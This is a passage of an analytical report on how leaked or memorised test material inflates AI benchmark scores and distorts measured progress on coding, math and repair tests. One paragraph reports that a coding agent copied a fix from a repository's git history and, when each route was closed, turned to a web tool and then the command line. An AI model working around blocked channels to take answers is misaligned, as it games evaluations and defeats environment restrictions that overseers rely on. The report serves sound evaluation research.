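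The comparison of Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro suits the question better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the October model is a further post-trained version of the K3 that Moonshot released in July. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches a base model to follow instructions and act as an agent. The two models therefore share their pre-training, and the extra recall of hidden rules must have developed during about three months of further work. Nine tasks against one is a small sample, but if the two models were equally prone to recall, a split that lopsided would arise by chance only about once in 60 comparisons.

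This shows a symptom growing at one company, but it doesn't yet show that b is growing. The study doesn't report Terminal-Bench scores without the affected tasks, so we can't tell how many points the recalled rules added. It also has no MaxxBench result for K3. If K3 had also dropped by 0.89 log-odds on the altered tasks, the inflation on them would have been constant and wouldn't have affected the trend between the two models. The larger drop on MaxxBench in 2026 than on GSM1k in 2024 doesn't show that b grew either, because GSM1k matches the difficulty of existing arithmetic problems, while MaxxBench alters programming tasks.

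The trend in the best score can be distorted even if no developer changes its habits, because the record can pass between developers whose scores are inflated by different amounts. Among the four base models, the one with the highest ordinary score also recites the most test questions, as expected if recitation raises scores. Suppose two companies improve at the same true rate, but one has 0.4 log-odds more inflation. When that company overtakes the other, the public trend starts to include the extra inflation, and a line fitted across that date is too steep. Plotting each company's models separately removes this effect, provided that the company's habits stay the same between releases.

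## Rolling tests of mathematics, programming contests and general questions

Rewritten questions and recitation probes measure score inflation at one moment. A rolling test can in principle measure the rate of progress, but its questions change along with the models, so whether it does depends on how its maintainers gather, date and retire the questions.

### Contest problems with dates

Programming contests produce new problems every week, each with a public date and an automatic way to check answers. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems for *LiveCodeBench* from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024. A model solves a problem if its program passes all the tests, which average about 17 per problem. The researchers keep old problems but grade each model only on problems newer than its training cutoff, or newer than its release if the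 developer hasn't published a cutoff.

The dates also make it possible to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when the model was released. OpenAI gives November 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff, and the model did worse on problems published from that month on. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. That drop is 0.38 log-odds, close to the earlier estimates of 0.36 and 0.43 for the effect of leaked questions.

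Harder problems don't easily explain the drops. If LeetCode had made its contests harder in September 2023, every model's scores should have fallen then. Instead, the drops came at different dates, each near the model's own cutoff or release. GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff came before the first problem in the set, showed no large change in any month. But the Claude 3 models, which could have seen four months of the problems before their August 2023 cutoff, did about as well on later ones. On AtCoder problems, no model's scores changed much around its cutoff.

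Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench with HumanEval+, a version of the public HumanEval test with more thorough checks. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on HumanEval+ as on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but fine-tuned open-weight models did much better on HumanEval+. The smallest DeepSeek instruction-following model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy problems. The 33-billion-parameter version was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench as a whole (about 24% against 40%). The LiveCodeBench gap is 0.76 log-odds, or six months of progress at 1.5 log-odds a year. HumanEval+ therefore made open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were, but it probably had little effect on the trend in the best score, because commercial models set that score.

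### What a drop at the cutoff can show

Later work made such drops harder to interpret. Terry Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. Filtering left 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8), although they would be expected to do better on earlier papers because they train on large amounts of arXiv text.

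The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same source by removing important terms from the abstracts of 400 papers. The three models they tested scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On an older set of papers, three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. The researchers also had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the algorithm that solves them. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o had dropped at their cutoffs on the original wording, but did not clearly drop on the reworded problems.

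Terry Zhang and colleagues picked 40 papers that the language model OLMo 2 had certainly trained on, which was possible because its training data is public. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Out of 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions that o4-mini wrote. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Having read a paper apparently helps a model complete its sentences much more than it helps with a multi-step problem based on one of its theorems.

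In the notation used earlier, comparing scores before and after a cutoff measures the inflation b plus any change in difficulty d. Harder recent questions can therefore produce a drop without any leak, and easier ones can hide a leak. If the recent arXiv questions were easier by 0.3 log-odds, they would cancel inflation of 0.3, which would add six or seven points to the score of a model at 30%. Terry Zhang and colleagues suspect that the recent questions are easier, because the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones. They also say that the lack of a drop does not rule out contamination.

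The results of rewording LiveCodeBench problems with o4-mini also have two possible explanations. If scores fell on old problems, the models had probably memorised the original text, which would confirm contamination, but higher scores on new problems would mean that o4-mini had made them easier. The best evidence of contamination remains the staggered drops in LiveCodeBench scores, because models with different training cutoffs faced the same problems and a change in difficulty would have affected them all.

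The arXiv result is encouraging for measuring trends. If having read a paper does little to help a model answer multi-step questions that a language model wrote from it, those questions stay usable for longer after a model trains on the paper. For the same reason, they are poor at detecting whether it did.

### Slopes on programming contests

LiveCodeBench would give a reliable rate of progress if the strongest models of each period had all attempted the same problems and could not have seen them beforehand. The published scores fall short of this in different ways. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench 2408* lists scores on a fixed set of problems, version 6, which Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* dates to between August 2024 and May 2025. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the benchmark itself and published the results on its *LiveCodeBench* page. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench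 Pro* gives ratings on a harder successor. The public benchmark used for comparison is HumanEval, on which OpenAI reported 28.8% for its Codex model in July 2021 and Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The rates below are calculated from the first and last scores and the models' release dates.

| Test | First and last score | Period | Slope in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
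| HumanEval (public) | 28.8%, 92% | July 2021 to June 2024 | 1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 80.2%, 90.7% | April to November 2025 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, Vals AI | 88.5%, 90.5% | February to September 2026 | 0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | rating 2176, 2887 | August 2025 to February 2026 | 1.8 after conversion |

The version 6 slope runs from o4-mini to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Terry Zhang and colleagues list o4-mini's training cutoff as June 2024, before the earliest of these problems, so its score is clean. But they list January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, so Gemini 3 Pro could probably have trained on at least the first five months of problems. If that inflated Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.4 log-odds, about what the leak estimates suggest, the slope would fall from 1.5 to 0.8. The rolling trend could therefore be steeper or flatter than HumanEval's 1.1.

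The Vals AI slope from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Claude Fable 5.1, 0.4 log-odds a year, looks like a near halt in progress, but it depends heavily on the highest score a model could actually reach. If faulty problems or tests kept even a perfect programmer at 93%, the same two scores would give 1.2 log-odds a year. On 1 September 2026 the top seven models were within 2.3 points of each other, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

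The problems were also old by then. The latest version that Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* page mentions is version 6, whose newest problems date from spring 2025. A model released in September 2026 could have trained on all of them, so for the newest models LiveCodeBench is no more resistant to contamination than a public test.

Codesota's page also charts record scores over time, but a slope fitted to them would partly measure which scores the site happened to collect. The commercial record climbs in eight steps from 23.6% to 91.7%. One step goes from 26.8% straight to 72.8%, although GPT-4 Turbo had already reached about 40% in the original 2024 study. Codesota also dates Gemini 3 Pro's record to March 2026, four months after the model's release, and warns that the scores on the page may come from different versions of the problem set.

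LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its builders add new problems continuously, and olympiad medallists classify them by type. The original LiveCodeBench left out problems that were too hard for the models of 2024, which is one reason scores on it approached the maximum so quickly. In the first results on LiveCodeBench Pro, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

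Codesota rates each model as a contestant on the Codeforces scale, which runs from about 800 for a novice to 3800 for the best humans. Unlike a percentage score, this scale doesn't shift when new problems are added, because human contestants' results determine how hard each problem is, as anchor models' results do elsewhere. The ratings are 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

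Ratings of this type are log-odds in disguise. The chance that a solver with rating R solves a problem with rating r is

1 / (1 + 10^((r − R)/400))

so 174 rating points are worth one unit of log-odds on any single problem. The rise of 711 points from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro is then 4.1 log-odds in half a year, or 7.6 a year, five times the LiveCodeBench slope. Most of the difference is an effect of α, the parameter for how tightly a test's difficulties cluster. Imagine a test with problems spread evenly from 800 to 3800. The three models would score about 46%, 55% and 70% on it, a gain of 1.0 log-odds in half a year, or roughly 1.8 a year.

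This slope is similar to those from the other contests, but it is based on three ratings from two companies. It also assumes that the same problems are hard for models and humans. Models do well on problems that mainly require careful implementation and badly on those that need a subtle algorithmic idea, so a batch with more implementation problems would raise a model's rating even if the model had not improved.

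### LiveBench beside MMLU

LiveBench's maintainers retire questions and replace them with new ones based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. They also add harder versions of older public tasks, and programs check the answers against fixed solutions. According to *Position* (2026), they replace the whole test about every six months, so two editions more than six months apart have almost no questions in common.

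When *LiveBench* appeared in June 2024, the best models scored below 70%. Aigazine reported that Claude 4.5 Opus led with 76.2% around the turn of 2026. If the top score in 2024 was just under 70%, it rose by about 0.2 log-odds a year, and if it was 60%, it rose by about 0.5. Either rate would be much slower than progress on the programming tests.

The trend is flat because the test loses its easiest questions first. The anchor models' scores dropped 1.2% over the first two updates, which is roughly 0.05 log-odds. If every pair of monthly updates had the same effect, the questions would have become about 0.4 log-odds harder in 18 months, and the true slope would be between 0.5 and 0.8. This correction is a guess, because the maintainers overhauled the whole method shortly before Claude 4.5 Opus took the lead. They have also added a seventh category to the original six.

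According to Epoch AI's page on *LiveBench*, scores are comparable within a release because each release fixes its tasks. In the edition that Claude 4.5 Opus led, the next seven models were all within three points, and nearly all of them came out in the second half of 2025. These scores are too close together, over too short a time, to estimate a rate of progress. The average also hides large differences between subjects. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 94.5% in mathematics, where it has little room left to improve, and 63.3% in agentic coding.

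MMLU is no better as a public benchmark for comparison. Two scores from the previous section, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.9% from 2024 and ERNIE-5.5-Flash's 86.9% from 2026, give a gain of 0.2 log-odds a year. This matches LiveBench's lower figure, but the match is a coincidence, and the two scores compare one company's finished model with another's base model.

### Fresh text from papers and the web

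In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce ArxivRoll. They plan to build a new private test every six months from recent arXiv papers, use it once and then publish it. A program writes the questions, in which a model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage, or pick the passage that comes next.

To measure inflation, they divide the difference between a model's public and private scores by the average of the two:

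rugged score = 2 × (public − private) / (public + private)

Liang and colleagues found rugged scores from 0.48 to 1.41 among the open-weight models they tested, with Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families highest. In some families, including Phi, newer models had both better scores and higher rugged scores. The researchers conclude that overestimation is growing.

The rugged score cannot support that conclusion, because a harder private test can raise it even when no model has cheated. Blind guessing on the four-option ordering questions would score 25%, and many of the models scored between 20% and 30%. If a family of models stays at 25% on the private test while its public score improves from 50% to 80% without any leaked questions, its rugged score still rises from 0.67 to 1.05.

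Some models did far worse than guessing. Qwen3-14B got about 5% on the ordering questions, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got about 30%. Liang and colleagues cut off every answer after 50 tokens, so a model that reasons at length was probably stopped before it gave its answer. The ranking of the commercial models is also uncertain because they answered far fewer questions. Their reported errors of seven or eight points suggest roughly 40 questions per subject.

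ArxivRoll keeps its questions secret, but their text comes from public papers. Terry Zhang and colleagues found that having seen a paper helps models with fill-in questions that keep its original wording. Models from 2025 were also tested on the 2024b edition, and they may have trained on its papers. Future editions will have the same problem unless every model is tested on each one as soon as it appears.

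Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, drop questions altogether and measure how well a model predicts new text. A model that gives high probability to the words that actually come next could be used to compress the text into a smaller file. Their compression rate is the size of that file as a percentage of the original:

compression rate = 100 × (sum of −log₂ of each token's probability) / (8 × number of bytes)

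Eighty base models were tested on 7,000 samples from July 2026 of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, research papers and computer code. Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters had the best score, 6.0% (lower is better).

This design avoids the main weakness of rolling tests, because every model, old or new, gets the same text, and the text is newer than all of them. The researchers cannot rule out that some of it existed online earlier, but the difficulty is identical for all. The results therefore give a trend with a constant d. Among models of similar size, it looks like this:

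| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 6.7 | 7.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8.0 | 6.79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 7.6 | 7.05% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 8.2 | 6.80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | early 2026 | 9.0 | 6.59% |

Meta's models improved by 0.80 points in one year, and Alibaba's by 0.46 points in the following year and a half. Extra parameters account for only about 0.09 points of each gain, according to the formula Tan and colleagues fit for the effect of size. Models of this size thus kept getting better at predicting text, though more slowly after mid-2024. These figures may overstate recent progress, since older models know less about the events and topics of 2026. But the measure covers only base models, so it misses gains from post-training, including training models to reason at length.

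Compression rates on research papers and code agree closely with zero-shot MMLU scores across the 80 models, with a rank correlation of −0.88, so contamination has not substantially reordered base models on MMLU. The correlation is weaker evidence about rates of progress, because the models range from half a billion to 36 billion parameters and size alone improves both measures. An extra 0.4 log-odds of inflation in newer models' MMLU scores would barely change it. A regression of MMLU on compression rate with a term for release date would test for such inflation.

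### Mathematics contests and the AIME shift test

Researchers have run a regression of that kind on mathematics tests, where annual competitions supply new questions. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, gives competition problems to the leading models soon after each contest and flags models released later, which may have been trained on the problems. It treats each contest as a separate test with its own scores, rather than adding new questions to a single test.

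Only models that existed at the time of a contest have clean scores on it, so a single contest can't show a trend. Scores from different contests are hard to compare because the difficulty changes and the samples are small. The AIME, an American competition for school students, has two papers of 15 problems each year. If a model solves half of the 30 problems, its score has a standard error of nine percentage points from the choice of problems alone. The standard error of the difference between two years is about 0.5 in log-odds, equivalent to four months of progress at a rate of 1.5 log-odds a year.

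Public mathematics tests do give a long trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Hanlin Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best open-weight models of a given size reach. For 13-billion-parameter models on the hardest problems of MATH, a public collection of competition questions, the estimate rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in early 2026, or about 1.7 log-odds a year. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%, or 0.5 log-odds a year.

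They also compared models that had used the same amount of computing power in pre-training. From mid-2024 to March 2025, the best scores at equal computing power barely changed on four public tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Steadily growing contamination should have raised those scores, so it was probably not a large factor for open-weight models over those months. Scores on MATH did rise, but this comparison cannot separate better training from growing score inflation.

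To separate the two for the 2025 AIME, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, as a reference:

L(AIME 2025) = a + β·L(MATH-500) + γ·N + error

L is log-odds, as before, and N is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME questions came out, and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient β converts a gain on MATH-500 into the expected gain on the AIME. If newer models trained on the AIME questions, they should do better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive.

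Across the 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fall in the range that both groups cover, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Hanlin Zhang and colleagues see no clear evidence of inflation in this result but say they cannot rule out modest contamination. The result is quite weak, since a p-value of 0.15 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimate. If the true shift were exactly as large as the estimate, a study of this size would find it significant only about 30% of the time.

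N also misclassifies models because it uses the release date rather than the training cutoff, which determines whether a model could have seen leaked questions. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, so it counts as exposed, although its training data ended in June 2024, eight months before the contest. If only half of the newer models could have seen the questions, γ would reflect only half of the inflation among those models.

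MATH-500 causes a deeper problem, because it is public too. Write each score with the earlier formula, adding an inflation term for each test:

L(AIME) = α₁(C − D₁) + b₁

L(MATH-500) = α₂(C − D₂) + b₂

As before, C is capability, D difficulty and b inflation. Solving the second equation for C and putting it into the first gives β = α₁/α₂ and

γ = (change in b₁) − β × (change in b₂)

where the changes are between the older and the newer models. If all models have the same inflation on MATH-500, the second term is zero and the test works. If newer models have more, the test subtracts it from the inflation it is looking for. Suppose β is 1.5 and newer models have 0.2 log-odds more inflation on MATH-500. For a model at 95%, this is only about four extra correct answers out of 500. It would hide 0.3 log-odds of inflation on the AIME, enough to lift a model from 50% to 57%.

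γ can also overstate contamination. Many of the newer models reason at length before they answer, which may help more on the AIME than on the easier MATH-500 problems. That would make γ positive even without contamination. A small positive estimate could therefore come from a real leak that MATH-500 partly hides, from better reasoning, or from chance.

The next year's contest would make a better reference. Researchers could regress the 2025 AIME scores on the 2026 scores, using only models released before the 2026 contest. None of them could have trained on the 2026 questions, so b₂ would be zero and γ would measure inflation on the 2025 questions alone. But scores on only 30 problems are noisy, and noise in the reference makes the estimate of β too low. Since newer models are stronger on average, they would seem to beat their predicted scores, and γ would come out too high even without a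 leak.

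## Public, rolling and private tests of software repair

Software repair is closer to the work programmers are paid for than short, self-contained contest problems are. Researchers have built public, rolling and private tests of it around nearly the same task, so differences between the tests' trends are easier to interpret than differences between the trends of benchmarks such as LiveBench and MMLU.

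### How examiners grade a repair

Jimenez and colleagues introduced the format in 2023 with SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is built from an issue, which is a bug report or request that a user posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the code change the project's developers made to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before that change. It then works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing the code until it submits a fix.

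The examiner then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some come from the developers' own change and fail on the old code but pass on the repaired code. Others passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the fix has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Many of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or only one particular solution could pass the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. It released these that August as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard public test of coding agents.

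### SWE-bench Verified's trend, before and after its withdrawal

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a secondary compilation of Anthropic's announcements, lists scores from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus, reported in October 2024, to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then, progress seemed to have stalled. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark that month in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), noting that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

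Developers test their own models in their own harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop), sometimes on fewer than 500 tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) provides more comparable scores because it runs nearly every model in the same minimal harness, with a command line as the only tool.

| Series | Scores | Period | Slope in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
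| Anthropic's own reports | 22.0%, 81.4% | October 2024 to February 2026 | 2.2 |
| Best developer-reported score | 74.9%, 80.9% | Six months to February 2026 | 0.7 |
| Vals AI, GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.0%, 78.2% | August 2025 to February 2026 | 1.0 |
| Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 | 78.2%, 97.0% | February to July 2026 | 4.7 |

The first slope is too steep because it uses the date of the report instead of Claude 3 Opus's release in March 2024. Counting from the release gives 1.4 log-odds a year. Surprisingly, the last row shows that progress on the benchmark became almost five times faster after OpenAI had advised everyone to stop using it. By September 2026, seven models had scored 95% or more, and Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated.

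Changes to the test harness can also distort the trend. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on the same tasks rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results. Combining the old and new results in one trend would make the gain from the upgrade look like progress in the models.

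### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's audit covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They judged that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable solver.

In 49 of the tasks, the tests enforce a detail that the issue doesn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the task doesn't describe. For example, the developers of the mathematics package SymPy resolved three issues in a single change, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three. The remaining seven tasks have other problems.

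If a clean model can't pass any of the 82, its ceiling is 418 tasks out of 500, or 83.6%. Measured against a ceiling c, the log-odds become

L = ln( p / (c − p) )

and the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% goes from 0.7 log-odds a year to 2.5. The apparent stall may thus have been a steady climb towards a low ceiling. The corrected figure is fragile, however, because 80.9% is so close to 83.6% that a handful of tasks would change it a great deal. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%, which implies a higher ceiling.

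The scores from the summer of 2026 exceed this ceiling. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks. At most 418 of those were sound, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly impossible. Stronger models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests require, the reviewers may have been too pessimistic, or the answers may have been in the models' training data.

### Fixes the models remembered

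In the other half of the audit, OpenAI looked for such knowledge by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and up to 15 turns to get details from the other model. One judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the developers' fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identification number.

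OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model could recall, so the result shows that contamination occurred but not how extensive it was. It also doesn't show whether newer models can recall more tasks than older ones.

The two faults reinforce each other. Remembering the fix for a sound task adds little to a strong model's score, but when the tests demand an unmentioned name, a model that hasn't seen the fix almost always fails, and one that remembers the name can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning correctly identified roughly which version of Django, a web framework, introduced it. The model had apparently learned this from the release notes, so hiding the benchmark would not have prevented it.

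Above a score of about 84%, then, further gains on SWE-bench Verified would have to come mostly from the faulty tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty is weak evidence for this explanation. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the tasks that take a person under 15 minutes and 43% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in its August version, solved 97% of the quick tasks and all 42 of the long ones. Memorization could explain that result, because recalling a fix is no harder when the fix took a person longer to write. But a very able model that failed only where a test was faulty would show much the same pattern.

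The model may also find the fix in the test environment. In his talk *SWE-rebench*, Ibragim Badertdinov (2026), who helps run the rolling test of that name, says his team had rewound a project's code to before the fix but left the later versions in its history. Anthropic's agent Claude Code listed the whole history and copied the solution. When the team removed the later history, the agent fetched the original discussion from GitHub with its web tool, and when they blocked that tool, it used the command line instead. Epoch AI strips the later history and cuts off the network. Vals AI describes isolated sandboxes but mentions neither precaution, so lookups could account for some of the jump to 97%.

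Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could cover the 418 tasks outside the faulty group. The highest achievable score would then be near 100% again, though models would still get credit for fixes they had memorized.

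### New repair tasks every month

SWE-rebench, run by researchers at the cloud company Nebius, uses recent issues to avoid testing models on fixes they remember from training. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that collects issues and their fixes from GitHub, has a language model work out how to install each project, and keeps a task only if the developers' fix makes the failing tests pass. The researchers run every model five times in the same simple harness and flag any result that includes tasks older than the model's release.

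The same paper compares seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the fresh tasks, by 0.22 to 0.89 log-odds (0.52 on average). Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that automatic filtering lets through more unclear or unsolvable tasks than human review does, so part of this gap comes from the fresh tasks being harder.

The comparison includes two versions of DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024 and March 2025. The update raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 35.2% to 39.7%, but the score on fresh tasks went from 21.9% to 21.3%. If the update had produced the same gain in log-odds on fresh tasks, the score there would have been about 25%. The shortfall is a little over twice the error from run-to-run variation. This suggests that the gain on the public test was partly inflation, although the evidence comes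 from a single update.

### One model, 52% in January and 65% in February

By 2026 SWE-rebench covered about thirty models a month. Its monthly scores do not form a ready-made trend, because the same model can score differently from one edition to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January 2026 edition, according to the news site AI-Radar, and 65.3% of the 57 tasks in the February edition, according to the leaderboard page of SWE-rebench (2026).

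Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists 52.9% for the January edition instead. AI-Radar attributes that score to Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and the leaderboard's own notes support this, since they credit Claude Code with the widest coverage of tasks that month. The like-for-like figure is therefore 51.7%, and the 13.6-point rise is real. Other models rose too:

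| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 | Change in log-odds | SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 0.56 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | 0.55 | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 0.52 | 70.0% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 0.84 | 71.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 0.84 | 70.0% |

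The same model led both editions, so the correct gain for that month is zero, but a plot of the best score in each edition would show a gain of 0.56 log-odds, or 6.8 a year. The plot would have given the opposite error the month before, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56.5% in the December edition to 46.7% in January.

SWE-rebench changed several rules in February. It removed worked examples from the instructions, dropped its limit of 80 steps per task, and gave the names of the functions that the tests call for some tasks. That last change fixes the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified. The step limit seems to have mattered little. When the team doubled it in 2025 for GPT-5 at high effort, the score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. Without the limit, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 steps per task, and its score rose by 0.58 log-odds, about as much as the other models' scores.

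Claude Code has its own harness, so the removed examples and step limit didn't affect it. Its score rose by only 0.22 log-odds between the editions, which might be how much the easier tasks and added function names raised scores. But if it was copying fixes in January, its January score was too high and the measured rise is too small.

Chance could also explain much of the shift. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6 an error of 0.66 points, but this measures only how much five runs on the same tasks differ. Drawing 48 tasks one month and 57 the next adds an error of up to 0.4 log-odds to the difference between editions. With an error of 0.4, a shift of at least 0.6 would occur about one time in eight even if nothing else had changed.

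Using unchanged models as anchors removes most of the false trend. Some remains because Opus 4.6 was 0.56 log-odds ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January but only 0.29 ahead in February, so no single correction fits both models. The gap between SWE-rebench and the public test is just as unstable. Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 log-odds lower on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified in January and 0.6 lower in February, and a drop in contamination is very unlikely to explain that change within a month.

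### Old and new models on the same fresh tasks

Within one edition, all models face the same tasks under the same rules, so a comparison of older and newer models doesn't suffer from these shifts. The February edition includes six pairs of successive models from the same developer that Vals AI also ran on SWE-bench Verified:

| Older and newer model | SWE-bench Verified | Gain in log-odds | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
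|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0%, 77.4% | 0.38 | 60.0%, 60.7% | 0.03 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 | 69.4%, 76.4% | 0.36 | 58.7%, 62.7% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex | 72.4%, 78.0% | 0.30 | 56.8%, 58.2% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 75.8%, 78.2% | 0.14 | 64.4%, 62.8% | −0.07 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 | 60.2%, 70.0% | 0.43 | 57.4%, 58.5% | 0.05 |
| MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 | 74.2%, 73.8% | −0.02 | 54.6%, 51.9% | −0.11 |

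In all six pairs, the newer model gained more on the public test than on the fresh tasks, with average gains of 0.26 and 0.02 log-odds respectively. Two pairs are imperfect comparisons, but excluding them hardly changes the averages. Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting while SWE-rebench ran it at medium, and SWE-rebench contrasts Kimi K2.5 with the earlier "thinking" version in its notes. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 came out after the February tasks existed, which could only have raised their scores on the fresh test.

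SWE-rebench also has a ceiling. Given five attempts at each of the 57 tasks, no model solved more than 43 of them even once, so some tasks are probably faulty. Adjusting for a ceiling of 80% would multiply gains near a score of 60% by about 1.6, but the average would still be far below 0.26.

Another possible cause is that fresh tasks vary more in difficulty. Across the 19 models in both tables, each additional unit of log-odds on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to about 0.54 on SWE-rebench, or 0.33 without the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b. A gain of 0.26 on the public test should therefore correspond to a gain of 0.09 to 0.14 on the fresh one. The remaining shortfall of about 0.1 could be sampling error with only 57 tasks, and the 0.54 may be too low because models with more inflation have higher public scores.

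The best scores also rose more slowly on the fresh test. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they rose by 1.2 log-odds a year on SWE-bench Verified, the public test, and 0.6 on SWE-rebench, the fresh one. The gain on SWE-rebench amounts to about three tasks, so the ratio of one half is rough. Still, the pairs and the best scores both indicate that the public test overstated progress over these months.

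This comparison cannot yet cover the jump to 97%. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next edition pooled 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, and the first models tested on it included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither scores above 83% on Vals AI's public table. If the SWE-rebench scores of the summer's models rose by much less than 2.2 log-odds on one fixed set of tasks, most of the jump was inflation.

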